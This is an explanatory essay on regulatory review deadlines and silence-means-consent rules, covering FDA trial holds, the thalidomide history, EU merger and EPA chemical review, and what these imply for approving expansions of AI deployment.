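# Review deadlines and silence-means-consent rules: how they work, and what they would do to decisions on expanding AI deployment

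## What is a review clock, and what can happen when it runs out?

A review clock is the fixed period that a law or rule gives a regulator to act on a filing, such as a plan to test a drug, merge two companies or make a new chemical. Laws differ on what happens when the period ends. Under a silence-means-consent rule, which lawyers also call deemed or tacit approval, the applicant may go ahead if the regulator has not objected in time. Under an affirmative approval rule, the applicant must wait for the regulator to say yes, however long that takes. Both kinds of rule are decades old, and the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (AI) now includes a silence-means-consent rule for certain tests outside the laboratory.

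US drug law uses both for nearly the same filing. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application describing the drug and the planned trial. Under the ordinary rule, set out in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency has notified the company of a clinical hold, an order that a human trial may not start or must stop. If the FDA sends nothing, the company can begin dosing once the thirty days are up, as long as it follows the rules on consent and ethics review.

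Now suppose the trial is in emergency medicine, and the company wants to enroll unconscious patients under an exception from informed consent. It files the same kind of application with the FDA, which again has thirty days. But under the regulation that CustomsMobile reprints, this trial may not proceed without the FDA's prior written authorization. If the FDA hasn't responded after thirty days, the company with the ordinary trial can start treating patients, but the company with the emergency trial must keep waiting for authorization even though the deadline has passed.

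The two clocks are identical. The default, meaning the outcome if the regulator does nothing, is the opposite.

### The parts of a clock

A review clock's starting point can matter as much as its length. For a drug trial, the thirty days run from the day the FDA receives the application, and the agency must tell the company in writing which day that was. The EU Merger Regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), starts its first 25 working days on the working day after the European Commission receives the notification. If information is missing, the count begins only after the rest arrives. Under section 18a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, by contrast, merging companies can start the clock with an incomplete filing if they attach a statement of reasons for the gaps. Where a clock starts only once a filing is complete, whoever judges completeness can delay the start by calling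 the filing incomplete, and that is normally the same regulator the deadline is meant to speed up.

The applicant normally may not proceed while the clock runs. Regulators can lengthen this waiting period in several ways. Stopping the clock means suspending or restarting the count, usually because the filing is incomplete or the regulator has asked for more information. The EU merger clock pauses only exceptionally, when a company's own conduct has forced the Commission to demand information by formal decision or to order an inspection. The US agencies can ask the merging companies for more material during the first thirty days, and the wait can then last until thirty days after the companies answer, so its length depends a good deal on them. Applicants sometimes ask for a stop themselves. Under the rules for new chemicals in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Notice review period*, the count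 stops when an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the applicant's request for a suspension. An applicant would presumably request one when it would rather wait longer than be refused.

Review periods vary widely in length. A local telephone company that lowers a price waits seven days, under a provision that OpenJurist reproduces. Companies that want to merge electric utilities may wait 180 days, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, can add up to 180 more under title 16 of the U.S. Code. The EU merger clock counts working days, so a 25-day period lasts five weeks and the 90-day in-depth inquiry lasts eighteen weeks, or longer if there are holidays.

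How much a short review clock weakens a regulator also depends on what the regulator must show in order to object. The European Commission needs "serious doubts" to move a merger into an in-depth inquiry. The US merger agencies must ask a federal court if they want to hold a deal past the end of the waiting period. The EPA can object more easily, because section 2604 of title 15 of the U.S. Code requires it to restrict a new chemical if the available information is too thin for a reasoned evaluation. A short clock therefore does little harm to a regulator that can object because evidence is missing, but much more to one that has to persuade a judge.

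Finally, permission by silence is often provisional, because the regulator can still act after the clock has run out. Under US merger law, an agency's failure to act does not bar it from suing over the same deal at any later time. The FDA can put a hold on a trial that has already begun. The European Commission can revoke a clearance decision that rested on incorrect information from one of the companies. But withdrawing permission may not undo what has happened in the meantime. Where breaking up a merged company cannot restore the earlier situation, the EU Merger Regulation lets the Commission order other measures to restore it "as far as possible".

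### What can follow a missed deadline

Under a silence-means-consent rule, a request is approved if the reviewer doesn't answer before the deadline. If the European Commission misses its merger deadlines, the law treats the deal as though the Commission had declared it compatible with the common market. *Article 60* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies a similar rule to real-world tests of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in law enforcement or border control. If the national authority has not answered within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval.

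Silence can also mean refusal. Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it. Under OpenJurist's *16 USC 825l*, if FERC has not acted on the request in thirty days, the challenger may treat it as denied and go to court. Both kinds of silence can affect the same filing. In 2021 PJM, which runs the power grid for about fifty million people in the eastern United States, proposed new rules for its capacity market. FERC records that its commissioners split two against two, that the rules took effect without a decision that September, and that the request for rehearing failed in November because FERC had not acted on it.

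A third possibility is a right to sue for a decision, in which a court orders the regulator to decide without telling it which way. This works only if the regulator had a duty to act. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2023), Judge Roth recounts how an earlier group of challengers ran into that limit. Another appeals court held in 2016 that the Federal Power Act did not require FERC to act on a rate filing, so there was no failure to act for judges to review. Congress changed the law for deadlocks in 2018. The case suggests that under silence-means-consent rules, the regulator may have no remaining duty that an opponent can enforce, because silence has a legal effect of its own.

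A target deadline is a date by which a regulator is expected to decide. If the regulator misses it, the applicant does not automatically get permission, and the only consequence may be some embarrassment. The FDA's thirty-day deadline for the emergency trial is one example. The EPA's deadline for new chemicals is another, but it carries a small penalty. If the EPA is late, it must refund the applicant's fee and still make a decision, though it can keep the fee if it certifies that the applicant caused the delay.

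These four outcomes cover most cases, but there are others, such as a change in who decides. An EU country can ask to take over a merger case from the European Commission. If the Commission, despite a reminder, neither decides nor prepares to act within 65 working days, the law treats it as having handed the case over.

### Clock, default and burden of proof

A short review deadline does not have to come with silent approval, as the history of US chemical law shows. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a company could start making a new chemical if it had given the EPA at least 90 days' notice and met any applicable testing requirement. Congress rewrote the section in 2016. The basic period is still 90 days, but the company now has to wait for the EPA's determination, so silence no longer counts as approval.

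The burden of proof is separate from the default, and it can fall on the party the default favors. In 1981 Louisiana Power & Light, which supplied electricity to the city of Winnfield, filed a new price formula. Under the Federal Power Act, a new rate takes effect after a notice period unless FERC suspends it, for up to five months, to investigate. FERC suspended this one until December 12. The default favored the utility, but a utility that wants an increase still has to show at the hearing that the new rate is just and reasonable. Judge Scalia (1984), in *City of Winnfield, Louisiana v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, described this burden as the risk of failing to persuade, whoever supplies the evidence. The utility could not justify its formula, and on December 11 FERC adopted a decision that rejected it and allowed an increase under the old one. If the decision had come two days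 later, the utility could have begun charging the rate it had failed to justify, subject to refund.

The default outcome applies when nobody decides a case before the deadline. It is separate from the burden of proof, which determines the outcome when someone does decide but the evidence is inconclusive. Under a silence-means-consent rule, a heavy burden of proof on the applicant may never matter, because the applicant has to meet it only if the regulator finds time to contest the filing.

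### Ten clocks compared

The table gives the basic period and the main extensions.

| Filing | Length | What starts the clock | If the regulator is silent | Legal text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug trial, US | 30 days | FDA receives the application | Trial may begin | FindLaw, 21 CFR 312.40 |
| Drug trial without informed consent, US | 30 days | FDA receives the application | Trial may not begin | CustomsMobile, 21 CFR 312.20 |
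| New chemical, US | 90 days, plus up to 90 | Company submits notice | Production may not begin; EPA refunds the fee and must still decide | U.S. Code, 15 USC 2604 |
| Merger, US | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer); longer after a request for information | Agencies receive the filing, or a partial one with reasons | Deal may close; agencies can still sue | U.S. Code, 15 USC 18a |
| Merger, EU | 25 working days; 90 more for an in-depth inquiry | Working day after a complete notification; for the inquiry, the opening of proceedings | Deal counts as cleared | Official Journal of the European Union, Article 10 |
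| Electricity rate, US | 60 days | Utility gives FERC notice | New rate takes effect | U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, on 16 USC 824d |
| Request to rehear a FERC order | 30 days | Challenger files the request | Request counts as denied | OpenJurist, 16 USC 825l |
| Utility merger, US | 180 days, plus up to 180 | Company files the application | Application counts as granted, unless FERC has extended the time; then it must decide | U.S. Code, 16 USC 824b |
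| Local telephone price, US | 7 days for a cut, 15 for a rise | Company files the new price | Price takes effect and counts as lawful | OpenJurist, 47 USC 204 |
| Real-world test of high-risk AI, EU | 30 days | Developer submits the testing plan | Test counts as approved, unless national law does not provide for tacit approval | EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Article 60 |

In seven of the table's ten rows, the action can go ahead if the reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. The table is not a random sample, so the count means little, but the subjects may show a pattern. Five of the seven rows concern prices or corporate deals, where a refund or a later lawsuit can repair at least part of a mistake. The other two concern drug trials and AI tests.

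### Frontier models, CAISI and expansion decisions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the category just because better ones arrive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates such models for the US government. Its official name recently changed, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The change came amid a White House campaign to replace the term AI with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). NIST still lists a 2026 assessment under the older name. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may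 threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), it can evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes no power to approve or forbid a release.

An expansion decision is a decision to release an AI system, or to give a released one more users, places, abilities or autonomy, or fewer safeguards. Examples include opening a model to the public after a trial with a few hundred testers, letting a chatbot run code unattended, and removing a filter that blocked questions about pathogens. The nearest terms in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act are narrower. "Placing on the market" means first making a system available, and "putting into service" means supplying it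 for first use. Neither covers a later expansion of a system already in use, though the Act has separate rules for substantial modifications. US chemical law is a closer parallel. A company must give the EPA 90 days' notice before it makes a new substance, and also before it puts a substance to what the EPA has designated a "significant new use". When it designates such a use, the EPA must consider the projected volume, any change in the type of human exposure, and any increase in the magnitude and duration of exposure. Most of these factors would also make sense for a model that is about to gain users or abilities.

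## How does the FDA's 30-day window for starting human drug trials work?

The deadline for drug trials is the closest example in the table to a decision about an untested technology. The applicant often wants to give people a substance that no human has taken before, and the FDA has thirty days to stop the trial.

### From receipt to day 30

Congress set the 30-day window in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 355(i) of title 21, an application to start a trial must cover the trial's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and data from animal or earlier human studies. The sponsor, the company or researcher responsible for the trial, certifies that its basic safety reports are accurate. The FDA therefore judges the trial mainly on data the sponsor supplies.

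The application goes to a review division in the FDA's center for drugs or its center for biological products, where reviewers look at the toxicology, the clinical plan and the manufacturing. The reviewers don't spend all thirty days on one application. In its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the FDA notes that they also handle applications to sell drugs and problems with drugs already on the market, and it refers to "longstanding resource constraints".

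If the reviewers finish early and are satisfied, the FDA can tell the sponsor to go ahead before day 30.

The FDA can raise concerns about a trial and still count as silent. Under the regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the agency can write to a sponsor at any time about deficiencies or missing data, but the letter is only advice unless a hold order comes with it. The sponsor doesn't have to change the trial or even answer. Even if a reviewer sends a worried letter on day 28, the trial can start when the 30 days end unless the FDA also orders a hold.

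The division director, or someone acting for the director, can order a hold by telephone with a brief explanation, and has up to 30 more days to put the full reasons in writing. But unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. According to FDA guidance, such discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. Some of the applications that pass day 30 without a hold have therefore presumably changed during the review.

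### The grounds for a hold

Phase 1 is the stage at which a drug first goes into humans. The FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

- The subjects face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators named in the application lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the doctors running the trial what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
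- The application doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. There are exceptions, for instance if a parallel trial admits the excluded group.

In Phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works and study it in larger groups, the FDA can also object that the plan's design is clearly deficient for meeting its objectives. It can't object on that ground in Phase 1, so a poorly designed first trial can go ahead if it is safe enough and the paperwork is in order. The FDA can also hold a trial that lacks adequate controls if the trial is drawing patients away from a better study, if there isn't enough of the drug for both, or if the Commissioner decides that the trial would not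 be in the public interest.

The FDA can object because information is missing, as the EPA can with a new chemical, and this makes a thirty-day deadline much more workable. The burden falls on sponsors. Karim Mikhail, who runs the agency's center for biological products, writes in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors routinely submit too much data because they fear holds and are unsure what the FDA needs for a Phase 1 trial.

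### After a hold, silence keeps the trial shut

Suppose the FDA orders a hold on day 29 because the planned starting dose looks too high. The sponsor lowers the dose, answers every point in the hold order and asks the FDA to lift it. The FDA then has another 30 days to reply in writing with reasons. If it misses this deadline, the trial still cannot start, because the regulation requires the sponsor to wait until the FDA has told it that the hold is over, "notwithstanding the 30-calendar day response time".

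So the second thirty days are a target deadline, although the FDA is legally required to meet it. The sponsor of a held trial is in much the same position as the sponsor of the emergency trial in the previous section.

It makes sense that the FDA's silence can let a trial start but cannot lift a hold. Until an official finds something wrong, it is reasonable to presume that an adequate application describes an acceptable trial. The FDA imposes a hold because an official has identified a specific problem. If silence could lift the hold, a trial could proceed despite that finding of risk just because the agency had a backlog.

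A long hold can end the application. If every trial has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five years of inactivity it may terminate the application. The FDA first proposes termination, and if the sponsor doesn't respond within 30 days, the application ends. If the FDA finds an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, it can terminate the application at once and hold the hearing later.

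### How often does the FDA order a hold?

Lapteva and Pariser (2016), who were then at the FDA, examined the new applications that its drug center received in fiscal year 2013. The agency had put about 9 percent on hold. That rate suggests that reviewers were reading the applications in time, since a center that left most of them unread until after the deadline would put very few on hold. The rate doesn't show how many risky trials reviewers missed, and it understates how often the FDA steps in because it leaves out problems that sponsors fixed after a phone call.

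Newer figures are hard to find. ACRO (2026), the trade association for companies that run trials for drug makers, asked the FDA in August to publish how many Phase 1 applications it receives, how many it puts on hold, and what kinds of drugs those concern. Its members help prepare such applications, and they probably would not have asked if they had the numbers.

The FDA's reasons for holds range from serious to clerical. Bioprocess Online's *How To Ace Your FDA IND Submission* lists protocols that can't meet their stated objectives, missing safety monitoring, and vague rules for when to stop a trial. According to the column, the FDA could even impose a hold because the sponsor left out a standard form signed by the investigator.

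For judging a silence-means-consent rule, the hold rate matters less than how many trials began because nobody at the FDA had finished reading the application. Hold statistics can't show that number, because they don't distinguish applications that reviewers studied and found acceptable from those they never reached.

### Why silence is tolerable in an early trial

Most of the protection comes from the rules that surround the 30-day window. According to the definition in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart B*, Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and are typically closely monitored. Their small size limits how many people a mistake can hurt, but not how severe the harm to each person can be.

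Besides the FDA's silence, a sponsor needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that reviews research on people. The investigators must also follow the rules on informed consent. Both requirements apply whether or not anyone at the FDA has read the application.

Once dosing starts, the sponsor must report safety problems to the FDA quickly. It has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions. It must also report worrying results from animal studies or from trials elsewhere, including studies it did not run. If the FDA asks for more data, the sponsor has 15 days to provide it.

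The FDA can act on what it learns after the 30 days, because the statute allows a hold "at any time". A hold on a running trial stops recruitment, and patients already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. For most purposes, the agency has the same power on day 31 as on day 29, though it has lost the chance to protect the first few people in the trial.

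A drug that has passed through this window still can't go on sale until the FDA issues an order approving it, and the law requires the agency to refuse if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. Until Congress changed the law in 1962, the FDA's silence could also allow a drug to go on sale. Taking a drug off the market is also much harder than stopping a trial. A division director can stop a trial with a phone call, but to withdraw an approval the government must give notice and offer a hearing. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately, by finding an imminent hazard to public health, and the Secretary may not delegate that power. US drug law thus requires explicit approval for sales, where more people are exposed and a mistake is harder to halt, but not for trials.

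The thirty-day wait applies to a new application, not to each expansion of the research under it. Once the application is in effect, the sponsor can begin a further study, including a much larger Phase 2 trial, as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. The same rule covers a significant increase in the number of subjects in a Phase 1 trial, or a higher dose than the protocol allowed. The sponsor can ask to meet with the FDA before Phase 3, but under the regulations, scheduling a meeting isn't intended to delay the move to that phase. As more people receive the drug, the FDA relies on incoming reports and its power to order a hold. Most of the steps in expanding drug research therefore have no waiting period, which matters if drug trials are used as a model for expanding AI deployment gradually with a check at every step.

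### Changes to a drug already on sale

US law does have a system that sorts expansions by risk, but it applies to approved drugs. Under section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must categorize any change it wants to make to how an approved drug is made or labeled. For manufacturing changes, the category depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

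| Type of change | What the company files | When it may sell the changed drug | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major: substantial potential for harm | Supplement for prior approval | After the FDA approves it | A new formula |
| Moderate | Supplement with a 30-day wait | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects | A new container that doesn't affect the drug's quality |
| Certain changes that the rule lists | Supplement without a wait | When the FDA receives it | A stronger warning on the label |
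| Minor: minimal potential for harm | Annual report | At once | Less of an ingredient that only adds color |

The thirty-day tier is a limited silence-means-consent rule. During the wait, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs prior approval after all, or that information is missing, and either message blocks distribution. If the FDA says nothing, the company may start selling, but its supplement is still pending. The agency can later reject it and order the company to stop distributing what it made with the change.

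The company makes the initial choice of category for a change, and it has a reason to prefer a faster one. So the thirty days serve partly as a check on that choice. In that time, a reviewer only needs to notice that the change belongs in a stricter category, which is much less work than a full evaluation and probably suits a short deadline. The check is weaker for minor changes, since the FDA may not hear of them until the next annual report.

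A company can add or strengthen a warning on a drug's label as soon as the FDA receives its supplement (the application to change the label), but it generally needs approval before weakening one.

These rules are closer to a decision on expanding AI deployment than the trial window is, because they cover changes to a product already in use. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer might be able to add a safeguard immediately, but have to give notice and wait before offering a model to many more users, and get approval before removing a filter on questions about pathogens. The categories would be hard to draw up. Drug makers can measure purity and potency before and after a change, and they have decades of experience of which changes matter. It is harder to know in advance whether giving a frontier model a new tool, or letting it work unsupervised for longer, is a minor change.

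### China's move to implied permission

China used to require explicit approval before a trial, which often took many months. In 2018 its drug regulator switched to implied permission, which lets a sponsor begin if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days of accepting the application. A 2019 revision of the country's drug law wrote the rule into statute. In 2025 the regulator added a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs, including certain drugs for children and for rare diseases. Sponsors who use it must commit to starting the trial within twelve weeks of getting permission.

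Trials in China have since multiplied. China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials overtook the American share in 2021, according to the FDA's request for information, and HIT Consultant (2026) puts China's trial registrations in 2024 at more than 7,100, also above the US figure. Implied permission may well have removed a bottleneck inside China, but it can't explain why China overtook the US, which had a silence-means-consent rule throughout and has a shorter clock. The US clock runs a little over four weeks, compared with twelve weeks (60 working days) for China's standard route and six for its fast one.

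There is less evidence on what happened to safety. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* counted 298 suspensions among 9,542 registered trials, or 3.1 percent, and sponsors initiated all of them. That could mean Chinese sponsors stop troubled trials before the regulator has to, or that the regulator seldom uses its power to stop them. The 3.1 percent isn't comparable with the American hold rate, which is the share of new applications that the FDA blocked.

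### The FDA's 2026 pilot

The largest recent change around the FDA's 30-day window is a pilot program to shorten the path to a first human trial, which the agency proposed in June 2026. The stated reason is competition with China. Mikhail writes that Phase 1 trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States and nine months in China. The FDA (2026) announced the pilot's final design in September and took applications until October 30. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas has since spoken of significant public interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

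Under the pilot, the 30-day review still begins only when the complete application arrives, and the FDA wants to change what happens before and after it (Wicks, 2026, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). Abolishing the window would save only a month, while the gap Mikhail describes is about fifteen months. HIT Consultant reports an average of 380 days between a sponsor's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and the filing of its application. The 30-day review is a small part of the process, and much of the scrutiny a trial gets, from the sponsor's own staff as well as the FDA, may take place before the review starts.

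Under the pilot, sponsors work with "qualified research institutions", such as university hospitals or contract research companies, which advise on the toxicology, the clinical plan and the manufacturing. The FDA comments on each part as it develops instead of reviewing everything at once. It hopes to catch problems early enough to avoid holds, and it may clear some trials before day 30. The institutions only advise, and the FDA keeps the power to order a hold.

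Earlier feedback should help a regulator with a short deadline, since its reviewers would already know the application when the review period starts. But it could also constrain them. Although advice before filing is generally not binding, Wicks reports that the FDA said at a webinar in August that it intends to "stay true" to what it tells pilot participants. A reviewer who accepted the toxicology plan in spring may find it awkward to put the trial on hold because of that plan in autumn, even with good reason.

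The change after day 30 has received less attention. Ethics review, hospital contracts and site preparation often continue after the FDA's window has closed. Clinical Leader (2026) argues that such operational bottlenecks determine how soon the first patient gets the drug. The pilot tests whether sponsors can do this work while the FDA is still reviewing, and the agency said in the webinar that this may produce some of the biggest time savings. But the current delays also give the FDA an unofficial grace period. If a trial can't enroll anybody until day 90, a reviewer who spots a problem on day 40 can still order a hold before anyone has taken the drug. If the sites are ready on day 30, a missed deadline matters more because patients may already have taken the drug by the time the reviewer finds the problem.

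The outside institutions may come to favor the sponsors, because the FDA expects sponsors to pay them directly after the pilot. The FDA asked commenters how an institution can give an independent review while working as the sponsor's partner. ACRO, whose members want the role, proposed setting performance standards and removing institutions that fail to meet them. It also complained that it was unclear whether the pilot was meant to reduce holds, test the network of advisers, or find out whether the FDA could shorten the thirty days.

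## Why did US law stop letting silence approve new drugs and new chemicals?

Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Clinical trials can still begin this way. Until 2016, a company could also start producing a new chemical if the EPA did not act in time. Congress replaced both rules with a requirement for affirmative approval. It changed the drug rule after the thalidomide disaster, although silent approval had not caused that disaster. Under the new chemical rule, the EPA still has a review deadline but usually misses it.

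### Sixty days to stop a drug

Before 1938, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug without telling any federal agency. Then a company sold a sulfa drug dissolved in a toxic liquid, and more than 100 people soon died. Congress was already working on a stricter law and added a section on new drugs to it.

In that section the U.S. Congress (1938) let an application take effect on the sixtieth day after filing. The government could postpone the date by written notice, but to no later than 180 days after filing. To stop the drug, it had to offer the company a hearing and issue a refusal order before the application took effect. The grounds for refusal were broad and included having too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. So the company carried the burden of proof, but its application took effect if the government did nothing, as with the Louisiana utility's price formula.

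Reviewers could stop a drug more easily by finding its application incomplete than by holding a hearing. Under FDA regulations, the agency would not accept an application for filing if required material was missing, and the sixty-day review period began only at filing. The promoters of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer treatment, sent in an application in April 1954, and forty days later the government told them it was incomplete. They tried again in 1961 and received an eight-page list of deficiencies on day 57. Years later they argued in court that the applications had taken effect because the sixty days had passed. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973) because neither application had ever been filed, so the review period had never begun.

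The FDA used this completeness rule routinely. In *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956), Ralph Smith, then head of the agency's New Drug Branch, counted 10,350 applications since the law took effect. Of these, 7,365 had become effective and about 1,800 were incomplete. Companies had withdrawn some 500 more, usually after the FDA objected that they hadn't shown the drug was safe. Most of the rest turned out not to be new drugs, so there can have been few formal refusals. Although the law let a drug onto the market unless the FDA acted, a letter about missing material was usually enough to keep it off.

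### How Kelsey held back thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later her supervisors gave her an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already widely used in Europe. In her oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that they picked it for her because she was new and sleeping pills were supposed to be easy to review.

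All three people who reviewed the application found problems. The chemist had unanswered questions about how Merrell made the drug, and she noticed mistakes in the company's translations from German. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might be little evidence of its safety. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, which she remembered as about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to research.

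The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day review period, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes. Merrell sent more information, the reviewers found more deficiencies, and Merrell resubmitted.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety. That May she wrote that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not been open about it. She also asked about pregnancy, because she thought a drug that could harm an adult's nerves after several months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a label warning but did not want to run a study.

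Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. The FDA's objection was that nobody had shown the drug was safe, and she described its objections as largely theoretical. On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to deformed babies. Merrell withdrew its own application the following March.

The power to postpone would not have been enough. If the application had counted as filed in early September 1960, the 180-day limit would have expired in early March 1961, almost nine months before the news from Germany. By that March deadline, the FDA would have had to hold a hearing and formally refuse the application. It might well have won, since the law allowed refusal for lack of information, but it would have had about a dozen medical officers, several of them part-time, to make the case against a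 popular sleeping pill.

Merrell might have been able to force that fight. According to the Seventh Circuit, the regulations in force by 1961 let an applicant who disputed a finding that its application was incomplete have it filed "over protest", which started the statutory clock. Merrell arguably had grounds to dispute such a finding, because many of Kelsey's objections were about weak evidence rather than missing documents. She doesn't describe the company trying to use this procedure. Perhaps Merrell expected that one more round of data would satisfy her, or didn't want a hearing on the data it had.

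### Did the old rule fail?

The FDA's anniversary histories closely link the thalidomide case to the end of silent approval. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, credits Kelsey's persistence and lists the requirement for an affirmative decision among the reforms that followed. By contrast, the journalist Daniel Henninger argues in *Drug Lag* that the sixty-day system had worked without significant incident since 1938, and that the existing safety rules caught thalidomide early.

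Henninger is right that silent approval never put thalidomide on the US market, but his claim about the system as a whole is harder to accept. Kelsey recalled a constant fear that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and let the sixty days run out. On day 59 of every application, the office checked that a letter had gone out if there was any concern. Kelsey understood that one drug had still been approved by accident. If her secondhand figure is correct, one such approval in more than twenty years is a good record, but it depended on a reminder system and on reviewers willing to keep writing letters.

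Kelsey's personal importance is also debatable. The historian Cheryl Warsh told Scientific American that before Kelsey, Merrell's contact man had long lunches with FDA staff and everything tended to get passed. That seems exaggerated, since some 2,300 applications had stalled as incomplete or withdrawn by 1956. All three reviewers also supported the first letter to Merrell, and the chemist alone could have held up the application. Kelsey contributed more later, when she spotted the report of nerve damage and asked about pregnancy. A less curious medical officer could have accepted a warning label in the summer of 1961, and the drug would probably have been on sale by Christmas, Merrell's target.

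Correcting such a mistake would have been slow. Under the 1938 act the government had to give notice and offer a hearing before it could suspend an application that had taken effect. Kelsey called withdrawal "quite a tedious procedure" and gave that as a reason to settle every problem beforehand.

### The drug reached patients anyway

Thalidomide reached Americans as an experimental drug. The 1938 act required the government to exempt drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts. A company could therefore hand out an unapproved drug without first showing the FDA that it was safe to test, and no review deadline applied.

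Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty investigators, but it had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors. The FDA has since put the number at 1,200. The company's instructions to its salesmen, which the FDA obtained in 1962, described the drug as virtually ready for approval. Some doctors heard that they needn't bother much with records. Many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

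The FDA learned the scale of this only after Merrell had withdrawn its application. Merrell sent its first warning letters to a limited number of investigators in December 1961 and didn't warn the others until the following year. In April 1962 the FDA asked for the full list of investigators and began visiting the doctors to collect leftover pills and ask about pregnancies. It linked about ten deformed babies to Merrell's trial supplies and at least seven to thalidomide from overseas. Kelsey doubted that these were all the cases. Doctors had handed out the pills casually, and nobody knew how many miscarriages or stillbirths the drug had caused.

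The loose distribution also confused scientists in Germany. A researcher named Weicker suspected that a drug was causing deformities and asked American hospitals whether they had seen an increase. Only a center in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported one. Because Weicker had been led to think that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, the lack of other reports seemed to rule it out as the cause.

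The American cases came from Merrell's distribution of the drug to doctors, which the sixty-day review did not cover. A different default at the end of the sixty days would therefore not have prevented them. A review deadline for AI models would have the same weakness if a developer could give an unreviewed model to thousands of people by calling them testers.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten drug regulation for years. After a *Washington Post* article about Kelsey in July 1962, opposition collapsed. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

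The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) tightened the rules on drug trials, through which thalidomide had reached patients. They also ended approval by silence for drug sales, although thalidomide had not got through that way. The government could now require animal data before anyone tested a drug on people, signed commitments from the investigators, and proper records. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, unless they judged this not feasible or contrary to the patient's interests. To sell a drug, a company now needed an approval, and the government had 180 days to grant it or to offer a hearing on whether the application could be approved. The deadline was now only a target, because the drug stayed off the market if the government missed it.

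Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which makes the effect of the new default hard to isolate. Approvals were slow afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that Swiss patients got sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, about six years before Americans did. GAO attributed long approval times to vague FDA guidelines, reviewers who took too long to tell companies what was wrong, and companies that sent in incomplete applications and were slow to fix them. A silence-means-consent rule might have forced the FDA to answer sooner, but it would not have produced the missing data, and under the old practice the agency could have called those applications incomplete.

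### New chemicals: ninety days, then no limit

Congress ended silent approval for drugs in 1962 but adopted it for chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The 2016 amendments ended it for chemicals too, while keeping the ninety-day review deadline.

The EPA has rarely met the deadline since. GAO reported in February 2023 that, of the reviews the agency completed from 2017 through 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10 percent within ninety days. According to the National Law Review, there were 1,163 of these reviews, and between 53 and 90 percent of them took 181 days or more, which is more than twice the basic period.

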